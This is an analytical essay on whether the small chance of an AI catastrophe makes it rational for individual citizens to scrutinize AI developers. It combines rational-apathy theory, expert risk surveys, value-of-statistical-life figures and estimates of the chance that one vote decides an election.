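# Does a small chance of catastrophe make it rational for citizens to scrutinize AI developers?

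## Rational apathy and the objection from catastrophe

Rational apathy is inaction by someone whose own expected gain from monitoring or acting doesn't justify the time, effort or money required. Economists and legal scholars use the idea to explain why most voters know little about politics and why small shareholders rarely challenge the managers who run their companies. The same reasoning applies to citizens and AI developers, the companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic that build the most capable AI systems. Reading about these companies, voting with them in mind and writing to lawmakers about them all take time. One citizen's effort very probably won't change whether better rules are adopted, and if they are, people who did nothing benefit too. By this reasoning, most people are better off ignoring the subject.

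The usual objection is that AI might cause mass death or human extinction, and someone who could lose everything has a large stake even if the chance is small. An outcome like this, with low probability and extreme harm, is called a catastrophic tail risk.

Scrutiny here means a citizen's effort to learn what AI developers do and to act on it by voting, writing to lawmakers, donating or protesting. Oversight means the public rules and checks on developers that citizens hope to bring about through scrutiny.

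### Voters, large groups and small shareholders

The argument about voters goes back to *An Economic Theory of Political Action in a Democracy*, where Downs (1957) asked how much political information a rational person should acquire. He applied the ordinary economic rule that a person should acquire another piece of information if the return is worth more than the resources, mostly time, needed to get it. The return is the gain from voting for the right party instead of the wrong one. But unless a single vote decides the election, the same party takes office whichever way that vote goes, and the voter gains nothing by having chosen well. Downs granted that the chance of casting the deciding vote is above zero, but he thought it so small that the return would not justify spending even a trivial amount of time or other resources on information.

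Downs expected voters to pick up some "free" information from small talk, the newspaper in the barber shop and the car radio. He also listed four reasons why a rational person might seek out more: enjoying being informed, expecting a very close election, wanting to sway other people's votes, and wanting to lobby. The last two matter for AI because a good part of scrutiny consists of swaying votes and lobbying. Downs doubted that they change much for the ordinary voter, because few elections are close enough to be decided by one person's vote plus the votes of everyone that person can persuade.

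*The Logic of Collective Action* (Olson 1965) extended Downs's argument about voters to large groups in general. Olson rejected the assumption, held by many social scientists, that people who share an interest will act on it together much as one person acts on a private interest. His argument concerns what economists call a collective good, a benefit that reaches every member of a group whether or not they contributed to it. As the group grows, each member's share of the benefit shrinks and the cost of organizing rises, until nobody notices whether a given member contributes. Olson called a group of that size "latent". Its members may all agree on what they want and still do nothing. Getting them to act requires a selective incentive, a reward or penalty that depends on whether the individual contributed.

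Olson used the example of a stockholder in a large corporation, who has no incentive to challenge the managers however inept or corrupt they are. Corporate lawyers came to speak of rational apathy in this setting. Marks (1998) gives a worked example. A shareholder owns 0.01% of a company, and a change of management would raise the company's value by $10 million and the shareholder's stake by $1,000. Campaigning for the other shareholders' votes costs $100,000, which the company reimburses only if the campaign wins. Most of the other shareholders will not read the competing letters, since no single vote is likely to matter, so the campaign will probably fail. If its chance of winning is 10%, the campaigner can expect to gain $100 and lose $90,000. The managers therefore stay, although the shareholders together could have expected a gain of $1 million.

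Shareholders do behave roughly like this, although individual investors' voting is far from zero. Broadridge's *ProxyPulse* (2025) reports that individuals voted 28% of their shares that year, the lowest level in nine years, while institutions voted 76.6%. The gap fits the theory but doesn't prove it, because institutions differ from individuals in more than the size of their holdings. For instance, they can study an issue once and use that work when voting at many companies.

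Black (1990), in *Shareholder Passivity Reexamined*, thought that the theory fitted an older stock market better than the one of his own time, because funds had grown large and apathy makes "exponentially less sense as shareholdings grow". An investor with a bigger holding gains more from a good decision and also casts more of the votes that produce it. Only the first effect applies to citizens. Someone who comes to believe that AI could kill her sees that she has an enormous amount at stake, but she still has only one vote.

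### Apathy, ignorance and free riding

The differences between rational apathy, rational ignorance and free riding matter in the case of AI, though writers on this subject often treat them as the same thing.

People are rationally ignorant when they don't acquire information because they expect it to be worth less than the time, effort or money it would take to get. A voter who skips the candidates' positions on AI and votes out of party loyalty is rationally ignorant, but he still votes. OpenStax's *Voter Participation and Costs of Elections* stretches the term to cover people who stay home on election day, and so overlooks those who vote without being informed.

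Well-informed people can be rationally apathetic. A software engineer might know from her own work that a developer tests its systems poorly, but not write to her representative because she expects one letter to change nothing and would rather spend the evening on something else. More information about the testing would not change her decision, because she already knows it is poor.

Free riding is leaving others to provide a benefit that one will receive anyway. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) quotes the senior Democrat on a congressional committee, who spoke anonymously and favored a special committee on AI. The lawmaker said it would be "a waste" for staff to learn about AI extensively when the new panel could "do that work for me". One could fairly call this division of labor, but it becomes free riding if every member waits for the panel and none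 works to set it up.

Unlike apathy, free riding therefore requires someone else who might do the work. Olson described a small group in which free riding appears without apathy. Each member would gain so much from a collective good that he would profit even if he paid for it alone, yet each might hold back in the hope that another will pay. Olson doubted that they would keep making this mistake for long. Still, pointing to the size of the stakes may not cure inaction, because people with plenty to gain from acting can still wait for others to act.

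### The calculation for one citizen

Political scientists write the decision as a short formula:

U = pB − C

The net expected value of acting, U, is the chance p that the action changes the outcome, multiplied by the benefit B to the person if it does, minus the cost C. For Marks's shareholder, p is 0.1, B is $1,000 and C is $90,000, so U is minus $89,900. With the same p and C, a shareholder would need to gain $900,000 for the campaign to break even, which would require owning 9% of the company.

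For a citizen facing AI developers, p is marginal efficacy, the change that one person's action makes in the probability of better oversight, given what everyone else does. In an election, it is essentially the pivotal probability, the chance that one vote decides the result. Because p takes everyone else's actions as given, asking "what if everyone did that?" does not raise any one person's p. This holds even though nobody would watch the developers if all citizens reasoned their way to apathy. Downs accepted the same outcome for voters: each reasons the same way, no one makes the effort, and the benefit never appears.

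B, the expected stake, is the reduction in the chance of catastrophe that better oversight would bring, multiplied by how much the citizen would lose in the catastrophe. It would equal the whole value of a life only if catastrophe were certain without better oversight and impossible with it, but people who state the objection quickly tend to use that value for B.

C is mostly time. The figures below are guesses for an adult without technical training, accurate enough to give the order of magnitude. A safety report is a developer's account of the tests it ran on a new system and the dangers it found, and it can run to well over a hundred pages.

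| Form of scrutiny | Rough cost |
|---|---|
| Taking in AI news that arrives anyway | No extra hours |
| Reading one developer's safety report | 5 to 10 hours |
| Comparing candidates' positions on AI | 1 to 3 hours |
| Voting | About 1 hour |
| Writing to a lawmaker | Half an hour to 1 hour |
| Donating | A few minutes, plus the work that earned the money |
| Joining a protest | 4 to 8 hours |

Doing all of this once in a year would take about 12 to 23 hours, not counting the donation. At $30 an hour, 20 hours makes C equal to $600. Many people would do less. Writing only a letter takes very little time, but it also has a smaller p.

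### The argument and the objection

With the terms in place, the case for apathy has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The benefit that a citizen would personally receive from better oversight of AI developers is small.
2. One citizen's influence on whether better oversight comes about is negligible.
3. Scrutiny is costly.
4. So a citizen's expected gain from scrutiny is smaller than its cost, and apathy is rational.

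Premise 1 is hard to dispute for most regulation. Suppose a better rule on some consumer product would save a household $50 a year. Getting involved would cost the household $600, so it should stay out even if its efforts were certain to succeed, and the argument doesn't need premise 2.

The catastrophe objection is that premise 1 is false. AI might kill everyone, so if better oversight makes that less likely, it is worth a great deal to each citizen, even one who cares about nobody else. This does not affect premise 2 or premise 3, because higher stakes do not make a voter more likely to decide an election or a safety report quicker to read.

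Suppose, to use invented numbers, that better oversight would cut the chance of catastrophe from 3% to 2%, and that a citizen values what she would lose at $10 million. Her B is one percent of that, or $100,000, which is 2,000 times the $50 from the consumer rule. The objection therefore makes a real difference. Scrutiny that could not have been worth her time under any circumstances is now worth it if her 20 hours raise p, the probability of better oversight, by more than 0.006, or 0.6 percentage points. A senator's chief of staff could conceivably do that, but it looks far out of reach for one voter among tens of millions. If it is, premises 2 and 3 are enough to support the conclusion without premise 1.

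Downs had already dismissed an objection of this form. He wrote that the return from voting correctly is infinitesimal "no matter how tremendous a loss" the voter would suffer under the wrong party. Taken literally, this cannot be right, because he had granted that p is above zero, and any number above zero, multiplied by a large enough B, will exceed a fixed C. His reasoning supports the more modest claim that p is too small for pB to exceed C when the losses are of the size that elections normally decide. Whether p is also too small when the loss is extinction has to be calculated, and Downs did not do so.

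Olson came closer to the problem. He assumed that the collective goods large groups want cost more than any one member would gain from them, but he conceded in a footnote that there could be exceptions. If the total benefit exceeded the cost a thousandfold or a millionfold, a single member might find it worthwhile to provide a little of the good for everybody. He called this case empirically trivial. Protection from extinction looks like a candidate for it, especially since a person's life is worth as much to them whether ten people or eight billion are in danger, unlike a shareholder's part of a gain, which shrinks as the number of shareholders grows. But Olson's exception requires a member who can provide some of the good alone, and an ordinary citizen cannot do that with AI oversight; she can only slightly raise the chance of getting it.

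The dispute is therefore about whether a larger B can make up for a very small p, and the answer may differ between citizens. A self-interested person's B is limited to what she herself can lose. The limit is far higher for someone with social preferences, who also gives weight to other people's welfare and so can count their deaths too.

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon, who had quit Anthropic after four months and given up his equity, wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who still worked there, publicly agreed. These statements are evidence of what some insiders believe, though they don't measure the risk itself, and a citizen who finds them credible has grounds for a larger B. Her p depends more on Congress. Within days, dozens of members called for urgent action, as Solender reported on September 11, and lawmakers are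 presumably easier to persuade before they have settled on a position. But the House had four working days left before the November elections, and Speaker Mike Johnson planned to use them for a narrow bill on data centers and had given no sign of a broader AI bill.

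## How much one citizen stands to lose

The expected stake, B in the formula above, counts only the part of the risk that better oversight would remove. If AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone without better oversight and a 9% chance with it, only one percentage point counts toward B. People who argue from catastrophe often use the full 10% instead, and conclude that each person stands to lose a tenth of a life.

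The total risk only sets an upper limit on a citizen's stake. Someone who puts the risk at 50% may have a small stake, for example because she expects other countries to build the same systems however strictly her own regulates them. Someone who puts the risk at 2% and thinks good rules would halve it has a stake of one percentage point, the same as the person who started from 10%.

### Estimates of the risk

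Most surveys cover only the total risk. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to what B requires, because its experts estimated the risk both with and without efforts to reduce it. It was a Delphi study, in which participants answer anonymously over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing the others' answers and reasons. The 272 experts from 37 countries answered between September and November 2025. For each kind of AI risk they knew about, out of 24, they spread 100 percentage points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, looking five years ahead.

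The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm by 2030 if governments and organizations carried on as they were. The highest estimate was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities such as deception or weapons design. That estimate fell to 12% if they made "pragmatic and cost-effective" efforts. The estimate for misalignment, where AI systems pursue goals that conflict with human ones, fell by eight points to 9%. No estimate fell below 5%.

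A ten-point drop in the probability of catastrophe can mean a much smaller drop in one citizen's chance of dying. The study counted an outcome as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people, cost more than $100 billion or did comparable damage to something intangible, such as democratic norms. A cyberattack could pass the financial threshold without killing anyone. A disaster that killed a million people would kill about one in 8,000 of the world's population, so cutting its probability by ten points would lower the average person's chance of death by about one in 80,000, or 1/800 of a percentage point.

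The gap between the two scenarios doesn't measure the effect of oversight either. Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept the description of the efforts short, and they acknowledge that different experts may have imagined different policies. Companies' voluntary actions could also account for some of the drop. Readers also can't add up the 24 figures, because one disaster might fall under several headings.

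Other estimates concern outcomes much closer to everyone dying. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) cites Katja Grace and colleagues' survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers, whose median estimate of the existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. Saeri and colleagues cite the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a forecasting exercise on threats to humanity. *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, by Shulman and Thornley, relies mainly on the philosopher Toby Ord. Ord defines an existential catastrophe as one that destroys humanity's long-term potential, which could happen without killing everyone.

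| Who gave the estimate | Outcome | Period | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi panel, current practices | Catastrophic harm from dangerous capabilities | 2025 to 2030 | 21.5% |
| Delphi panel, pragmatic efforts | The same | 2025 to 2030 | 12% |
| Tournament forecasters | About 800 million deaths or more | By 2030 | 0.01% to 0.35% |
| Tournament forecasters | Human extinction from AI | This century | About 3% |
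| AI researchers (median) | Existential risk from AI | Varies by question | 5% or 10% |
| Toby Ord | Existential catastrophe from AI | 100 years | 10% |

Much of the spread in the table comes from the different outcomes and periods, but people also disagree about the same outcome. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, contrasts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 99%, with Yann LeCun, who thinks it is effectively zero. Field surveyed 111 AI experts and found that 77% thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 43% thought that people generally overstate those risks. At least a fifth must have agreed with both statements, which are compatible because a risk can be overstated and still deserve work.

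Selection bias probably pushes many of these estimates up. Only 10% of the people Field contacted replied. Saeri and colleagues let experts nominate themselves and had each rate only the risks in their own specialty, which they may have entered because those risks worried them. They also note that domain experts often give much higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) do. Other pressures push the estimates down. *The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) points out that people easily dismiss a danger that has never materialized, however large it really is. In Field's survey, the least worried experts were also the least familiar with AI safety concepts, although this may only mean that people who aren't worried don't read about AI safety.

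None of these surveys estimates how far oversight would lower a person's chance of death. On a related question, Shulman and Thornley think a ten-year US program against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters would reduce the chance of a catastrophe killing five billion or more people by at least 0.1 percentage points, with 0.5 points a better estimate. They defend the lower figure by asking whether the program would prevent such a catastrophe in one of every thousand worlds that, as far as anyone can tell, are like ours. Their claim that it would is an intuition, though it seems a modest one.

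### The $130,000 example

The other half of B is what a person loses by dying. Regulators put a money figure on this, called the value of a statistical life, which they infer from what people will pay for small reductions in their own risk. *Mortality Risk Valuation*, a guide from the US Environmental Protection Agency, gives the example of 100,000 people who would each pay $100 to cut their risk of dying over the next year by one in 100,000. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent, on average, one death, so the value of a statistical life in this group is $10 million. Economists also infer the value from behavior, such as the extra pay that workers demand for dangerous jobs.

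Current US figures are somewhat higher. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) now gives $14.2 million for analyses in 2025 prices. Kearsley (2026), in *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026*, gives the health department's central estimate as $14.1 million, with a range from $6.6 million to $21.5 million. A round $13 million is slightly low but well inside that range. If better oversight lowers a citizen's chance of death by one percentage point, then:

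B = 0.01 × $13,000,000 = $130,000

The health department's range would move this to anywhere between $66,000 and $215,000, a factor of about three. The assumed reduction in risk matters far more:

| Assumed fall in one person's chance of death | B at $13 million |
|---|---|
| 1 percentage point (the example) | $130,000 |
| 0.33 points (heavy spending on AI safety, in Jones's baseline case) | $43,000 |
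| 0.28 points (the better estimate of Shulman and Thornley, for three dangers together) | $36,000 |
| 0.056 points (their cautious estimate) | $7,200 |
| 0.00125 points (ten points off the chance of a disaster killing one million) | $160 |

So the example's assumptions favor the catastrophe objection. If the risk is constant, Ord's 10% over a century is about 1% per decade, and oversight would have to remove nearly all of that to reduce the risk by one percentage point within ten years. For someone who accepts the researchers' median of 5% or 10%, oversight would have to remove a much smaller share of the risk to achieve the same reduction.

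Readers may doubt that many people would actually pay the $130,000. The EPA warns that the value of a statistical life is not what anyone would pay to prevent a certain death, and its rules reduce risk by at most about one in 1,000 per year. A one-point reduction spread over a decade is about one in 1,000 per year, the top of that range. For larger reductions, people's wealth limits what they can pay. A person who would pay $130 to avoid a one-in-100,000 risk of death can't pay $13 million to avoid certain death if she doesn't have it. If everything she owns and could borrow comes to $500,000, she can't pay at the same rate to avoid a 4% risk, which would take $520,000. By Kearsley's figures, the median US worker earns about $20 an hour after tax, or roughly $40,000 for a full year, so even $130,000 is more than three years' pay.

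This isn't a serious problem, because nobody is selling citizens guaranteed oversight. One citizen's action lowers her own risk by one percentage point multiplied by p, the chance that her action makes the difference. If p were, for illustration, one in a million, her risk would fall by one in 100 million, which is worth 13 cents to her. The value of a statistical life applies to changes this small, as long as her overall risk of dying isn't already very high. The $130,000 is therefore a sound step in calculating pB, though it is far more than most people could pay.

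Timing lowers the loss a little, because a death ten years from now takes fewer years of life from a 40-year-old than a death today, and people generally value later benefits less. At a discount rate of 3% a year, a $130,000 benefit that arrives in ten years is worth about $97,000 now. At 7%, it is worth about $66,000.

Fortune (2026) published a commentary attacking the EPA for no longer counting the value of lives saved when it assesses rules on fine particles and ozone. The agency had previously used about $11.7 million per person. That decision could change which rules the government adopts, but it doesn't change how much a citizen's life is worth to her.

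### Benefits that oversight might delay

The calculation so far counts only the danger that oversight removes. Rules that slow AI development might also postpone medical treatments and economic growth, so a self-interested citizen has to subtract what she would lose from the delay.

In an earlier paper on this trade-off, *The AI Dilemma* (2024), Jones asked how large a one-time risk of human extinction people should accept in exchange for AI that raises economic growth to 10% a year. He found that relatively large risks can be worth taking if AI also reduces mortality, because people would then be risking years of life to gain more of them. Extra consumption is worth less and less to people who already have plenty, but someone who expects to die of cancer may reasonably gamble on a technology that could either cure her or kill her.

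How much risk is worth accepting depends on what happens without AI. An online commentary on Jones's paper *The AI Dilemma* extends his model to allow for economic growth from sources other than AI and for a pause for safety work. Such growth weakens the case for accepting a high risk, because people give up less by waiting.

In the running example, the value of oversight to a citizen depends on how many deaths the delay would cause. Shulman and Thornley calculate that 6.45% of Americans alive today will die over the next decade from causes other than a global catastrophe. If faster AI development would have prevented a tenth of those deaths, and oversight delays all of this benefit until the decade is over, then oversight raises the average citizen's risk of ordinary death by 0.645 percentage points. Her net gain from oversight shrinks from one point to 0.355, which is worth about $46,000.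 If AI would have prevented more than about 15% of the deaths, she is better off without the oversight.

These are large assumptions. Medical advances take years to reach patients, and much of the proposed oversight, such as outside testing before release, need not delay them by close to a decade. But B depends on the kind of oversight. A citizen who expects strict rules to hold up cures could have a large positive stake in safety testing and a negative one in a long moratorium. Age also matters, since an 80-year-old has less time to wait for a cure than a 20-year-old and fewer years to lose in a catastrophe.

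### Fat tails and impatience

Economists have also argued about whether catastrophes should be assessed by multiplying probability by loss. Martin Weitzman made the best-known case against it in 2009, writing about climate change. His argument depends on how quickly probabilities fall as losses grow. Suppose each possible loss in a series is ten times worse than the one before. If each is also a hundred times less likely, it adds only a tenth as much to the expected loss as the one before, and the total is finite. If each is only five times less likely, it adds twice as much, and the total grows without limit. Statisticians say that a distribution has a fat tail if its probabilities fall slowly.

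Weitzman thought that where people have little experience to learn from, they don't know how widely outcomes vary, so they should assign more probability to extreme ones (a distribution with "fat tails"). He combined this with a standard economic assumption, that the harm to a person grows without limit as her consumption approaches zero. Together, these imply that society should give up almost everything to avoid even a remote catastrophe. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) cites the argument to support aggressive precaution when uncertainty about catastrophe is deep.

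Weitzman's critics mostly attacked his assumption about harm. William Nordhaus observed that people routinely accept small risks of death for modest gains, which they would not do if dying were infinitely bad for them. Robert Pindyck showed that if the harm has an upper limit, a fat tail need not justify more spending than a thin one. Weitzman also recognized the problem, and used something like the value of a statistical life to keep his result finite.

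The critics are right about a citizen who cares only about herself. She can lose her life only once, and if that loss is valued at $13 million, B can't exceed $13 million, however fat the tail. The part of Weitzman's argument that still applies to her is that the lack of any precedent for an AI catastrophe is a poor reason to treat its chance as zero. Unlimited losses are relevant only to people who count more than their own lives.

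Growiec and Prettner come to a surprising conclusion from the opposite direction. They argue that the greater the threat of extinction, the less reason people have to invest in preventing it. In their model a person faces a constant yearly chance m of dying individually and a constant yearly chance M that humanity dies out. She discounts the future only because she might not live to see it, and her expected lifetime utility is:

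EU = Σ (1 − m)ᵗ (1 − M)ᵗ u(cₜ)

Here u(cₜ) is the utility of what she consumes in year t. A purely selfish person discounts at a rate of roughly m + M and doesn't care whether she dies alone or with everyone else. (People who care about their descendants do care, because children live on after an ordinary death but not after extinction.) With m at 1% and M at 0.1%, a benefit 20 years away has about 80% as much weight as one today. If M rises to 1%, that falls to 67%. She becomes more impatient, and all long-term projects look worse to her, including projects to prevent extinction.

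The effect is real, but its importance depends on the project. In the same model, with utility constant at one unit per year, she can expect about 91 more years when M is 0.1% and about 50 when M is 1%. A one-time cut of one percentage point in her risk of death is then worth 0.9 years in the safer world and 0.5 in the more dangerous one. The paradox arises because the cut saves a shorter life in the more dangerous world. If the project instead removes M altogether, she can expect 100 years in either world, a gain of 9 years in the safer one and 50 in the more dangerous one. A higher risk therefore weakens the incentive to reduce it by a fixed amount but strengthens the incentive to eliminate it. Better oversight of AI could do either, so Growiec and Prettner's result gives no general reason to lower B when the danger grows.

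Their earlier paper, *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), includes a scenario in which the long-run risk of extinction looks almost negligible. A planner acting for everyone would still give up a substantial share of consumption to avoid that risk, particularly if the planner is patient and AI brings fast growth.

### What a society should spend

Shulman and Thornley argue that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes even if future generations count for nothing. They project that their program would cost less than $400 billion over ten years. On their cautious estimate, it would save 181,500 American lives in expectation. They value each life at $7 million, the bottom of the transportation department's range at the time, and discount the total at 7% a year for ten years, for a benefit of $646 billion. About $517 billion of that goes to Americans alive today. With their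 better estimate of the risk reduction, a central value of life and a 3% discount rate, the benefits are more than 20 times the cost.

The cautious version costs each American about $1,200, if divided among 330 million people, and is worth nearly $2,000 to her. A selfish voter should therefore want the government to buy it, even though she stands to lose far less than $130,000. The calculation is less relevant to AI than it may seem, since most of the money would go to preventing pandemics and only up to $10 billion to AI safety and governance.

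Jones considers only AI. He starts from the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of a year's economic output in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%. Many experts think AI poses at least as large a risk. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's economic output per person.

How much to spend then depends on how much the money reduces the risk. In Jones's baseline case, the risk is 1% over ten years, spending can remove at most half of it, and spending a full year's national output would remove a quarter of it. The best policy is to spend 15.8% of output every year for the decade, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. Jones also ran ten million simulations with other values, including risks from 0% to 2%. The best share averaged 8.1% of output, but it was zero in a third of the runs because the risk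 was very low or spending did little to reduce it. These averages depend on the ranges he chose, and nobody has measured how much spending reduces the risk. Still, he gets large numbers even without counting the welfare of future generations.

All of these results treat the population as a single decision maker. Jones tests whether any spending is worthwhile by multiplying its effectiveness by what people would pay to eliminate the removable risk. Spending is worthwhile if the product exceeds 1, and in his baseline it is 3. But effectiveness here means the effect of everyone spending together. If one American spends her own money and the other 330 million don't change what they do, she gets about one 330-millionth of the effect, and the product drops to roughly one in a hundred million. A selfish citizen acting alone would therefore spend nothing, even though the country as a whole spends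 15.8% of its output in the same model.

Her $130,000 can therefore be a good reason for her to want better oversight, and for her government to pay for it, even if it isn't a reason for her to spend an evening on it herself. Experts in the Delphi study similarly rated the public among the groups most vulnerable to AI risks but gave developers and governments the main responsibility for dealing with them. One wrote that the people affected "lack both the agency and systemic leverage to mitigate risk". Political action has an advantage over private spending because a vote or a letter can influence how the government spends everyone's money. How much that is worth to her depends on how likely she is to change the government's decision.

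## How much one citizen can change

Published estimates of the chance that one vote decides a large election range from about 1 in 10,000 to less than 1 in a number with thousands of digits. Most of that spread comes from a modeling mistake. A reasonable estimate is fairly easy to derive, and it gives the first part of p, the chance that one citizen's effort brings about better oversight.

### The chance of casting the deciding vote

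Take an election between two candidates in which a million other people vote. One more vote settles the result if the million split exactly evenly. (With an odd number of other voters, an extra vote can only make or break a tie, which is worth half as much, but there are two ways for the candidates to be one vote apart, so the answer comes out about the same.)

Suppose the polls suggest that the first candidate will get somewhere between 45% and 55%, and a citizen has no reason to think any result in that range likelier than another. The range contains about 100,000 possible vote counts, and one of them is a tie, so her chance of deciding the election is about 1 in 100,000. If two million other people vote, the same range contains 200,000 counts and her chance halves. The pivotal probability is therefore of order 1/n, where n is the number of other voters. More exactly:

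chance of a tie ≈ f(½) / n

f(½) is the height of the probability curve for the vote share at 50%. In the example it is 10, because the probability is spread evenly over a tenth of the scale. If the plausible range ran from 52% to 62%, f(½) would be practically zero and so would her chance, so the 1/n rule holds only when a tie is a realistic outcome.

Ord, in *Casting the Decisive Vote* (2023), found a way to get a minimum without knowing the curve. He needs only n and the underdog's chance of winning, and he assumes that the curve has a single peak. At least one side of the 50% mark then doesn't contain the peak, and on that side the probability never falls as the result gets closer to a tie. One candidate or the other wins on that side, so its total probability is at least the underdog's chance. The side contains n/2 possible results. A tie is at least as likely as any of them, so it is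 at least as likely as their average:

pivotal probability ≥ 2 × (underdog's chance) / n

In an even race, this gives 1/n. If the underdog has a 10% chance of winning, it gives one-fifth of that, and if she has a 1% chance, one-fiftieth. So in any simple election whose result isn't a foregone conclusion, the chance can't be much lower than 1/n. It can be far lower in a one-sided election, such as a presidential vote in California. Andrew Gelman, a statistician at Columbia University, discusses Ord's proof in *A new argument for estimating the probability that your vote will be decisive* and points out that the chance of a tie there is far below 1/n, where n is the state's 15 to 20 million voters.

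Both Ord and Gelman (2016) argue that one vote's chance of deciding a large election is almost the same whether or not close counts go to recounts and courts. They are answering a common objection that, because of these disputes, a single vote never decides the result. Suppose that court rulings make a candidate's chance of winning rise steadily from zero to 100% across a range of 1,000 vote counts. One more vote then adds only a tenth of a percentage point to that chance, but the count is about a thousand times more likely to land somewhere in the range than on an exact tie, so the two effects cancel.

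### Why coin flips give the wrong answer

The extreme figures come from a model in which each voter independently chooses the first candidate with the same probability q. In 1965, John Banzhaf set q at exactly 50% and got a chance of roughly 1 in √n that one vote decides an election with n voters, or about 1 in 1,000 for a million voters. Jason Brennan used the same model in 2011, but with q at a value such as 50.5%, and got about 1 in 10^2,659 for an election the size of the 2004 presidential race.

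Ord explains how the same model can give a tie very different probabilities. In a million coin flips, the share of heads has a standard deviation of only 0.05 percentage points. Setting q at 50.5% therefore makes it nearly certain that the first candidate will get between 50.35% and 50.65% of the vote. A tie is ten standard deviations away, and its chance under the model is less than 1 in 10^24. If q is exactly 50%, the distribution is just as narrow but centered on a tie.

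No forecaster knows voters' leanings that precisely. If q could be anywhere from 40% to 60%, the model gives about 5/n, which is back in the range of the simple derivation. Brennan's figure also conflicts with the 1985 election in the Australian state of Victoria, where 2,461,708 people voted and control of the upper house depended on a single vote in one province. Under Brennan's model, nobody should expect to see this happen in the lifetime of the universe.

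### Estimates for presidential elections

Under the US electoral college, one vote decides the presidency if the voter's state is tied and the winner needs that state's electoral votes. In *What is the probability your vote will make a difference?*, Gelman, Silver and Edlin (2009) estimated both chances from state forecasts a week before the 2008 election and multiplied them. The average American voter had a 1 in 60 million chance of deciding the election, compared with about 1 in 10 million for voters in New Mexico, Virginia, New Hampshire and Colorado. The Honolulu Advertiser reported a more exact figure for New Mexico, 1 in 6.1 million.

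Estimates for later elections are higher in the closest states. For 2016, Gelman put the chance of one vote deciding the election at 1 in a million in New Hampshire and Colorado, and at 1 in a billion or less in the safest states. For 2024, Eric Neyman's *The value of a vote in the 2024 presidential election* put it at 1 in 3 million in Pennsylvania. He raised this to about 1 in a million a week before election day because the race had stayed close. The very low figures deserve less trust than the others. When a reader argued that fraud or a freak event could easily outweigh a one-in-a-billion chance, Gelman agreed that numbers that small are speculative, but he defended the 1 in a million.

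A vote might also matter without deciding the election. Gelman recommends voting even in safe states, partly because the national margin affects how strong a mandate the winner appears to have. But one vote's share of that effect is also small. If an extra million votes made the winner ten percentage points more likely to improve AI oversight, each vote would raise the probability by an average of 1 in 10 million. Even that estimate seems too high, because a vote for president doesn't show whether the voter was thinking of AI.

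### From a vote to a lower risk

Electing a candidate makes people safer only if the winner gets a better law passed, developers change what they do because of it, and the change reduces the danger. Suppose a citizen's preferred candidate is ten percentage points more likely than the opponent to bring about better oversight. Her vote's effect on oversight depends on that difference. If both candidates would sign the same bill, her vote does nothing for oversight even if it decides the election.

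The running example put her expected stake at $130,000, assuming that better oversight would lower her chance of death by one percentage point. For an average voter in 2008, the value of a vote is then:

$130,000 × 1/60,000,000 × 0.10 ≈ $0.0002

That is two-hundredths of a cent. Her 20 hours of scrutiny cost $600, nearly three million times as much.

The $130,000 figure is calculated as if the last two links were certain to hold, so a citizen who doubts them has to reduce it further. The table uses an invented 50% chance for each link.

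| Link | Assumed chance | Chance of getting this far | Value to her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her vote decides who wins | 1 in 60 million | 1 in 60 million | 0.2 cents |
| The winner improves the law and the loser would not have | 10% | 1 in 600 million | 0.02 cents |
| Developers change their conduct | 50% | 1 in 1.2 billion | 0.01 cents |
| The change lowers her risk by one point | 50% | 1 in 2.4 billion | 0.005 cents |

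Raising the stake doesn't make voting worthwhile for a self-interested voter outside the closest states. Suppose she were certain to die under one candidate and survive under the other. If her life is valued at $13 million, a 1 in 60 million chance of deciding the election is worth about 22 cents to her, less than the value of the time she would spend walking to the polling station. In the closest states of 2016, her chance would have been worth $13, or 26 minutes of her time. For a self-interested voter, this is the most favorable case for the catastrophe objection.

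Gelman does the same calculation for ordinary politics in *Why vote?*. If a candidate's victory is worth $10,000 to a voter and her chance of deciding the election is 1 in 10 million, her expected benefit from voting is a tenth of a cent. He still thinks voting can be rational, but only because voters care about benefits to other people.

It's more useful to ask how much influence she would need to break even:

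p = C / B = 600 / 130,000 ≈ 1/217

To be worthwhile, her 20 hours must raise the probability of better oversight by almost half a percentage point. An hour spent voting would need to raise it by about 1 in 4,300, and a half-hour letter by about 1 in 8,700. A $3,500 donation would need to raise it by 1 in 37, and no donation above $130,000 could be worthwhile on this basis, since complete success is worth only $130,000 to her.

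### Local votes and calls to legislators

Fewer people vote in local elections, so each vote is more likely to decide one. But local officials have little power over AI developers. They do have some say over where data centers go. Voters rejected AI data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures in November 2026 (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). In an evenly balanced local vote with 20,000 voters, Ord's minimum chance that one vote decides the result is 1 in 20,000. That vote would be worth $6.50 to the citizen if blocking one data center were certain to bring the entire one-point reduction in risk, but the company would probably build somewhere else.

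Citizens can also try to influence policy without going through an election, by calling or writing to a legislator. The best evidence that this works is *Call Your Legislator* (2015), a field experiment by Daniel Bergan and Richard Cole. They randomly chose which of Michigan's state legislators would receive phone calls from constituents about an anti-bullying bill. Because the choice was random, a difference in how the two groups voted is good evidence that the calls caused it. The calls made legislators about 12 percentage points more likely to support the bill.

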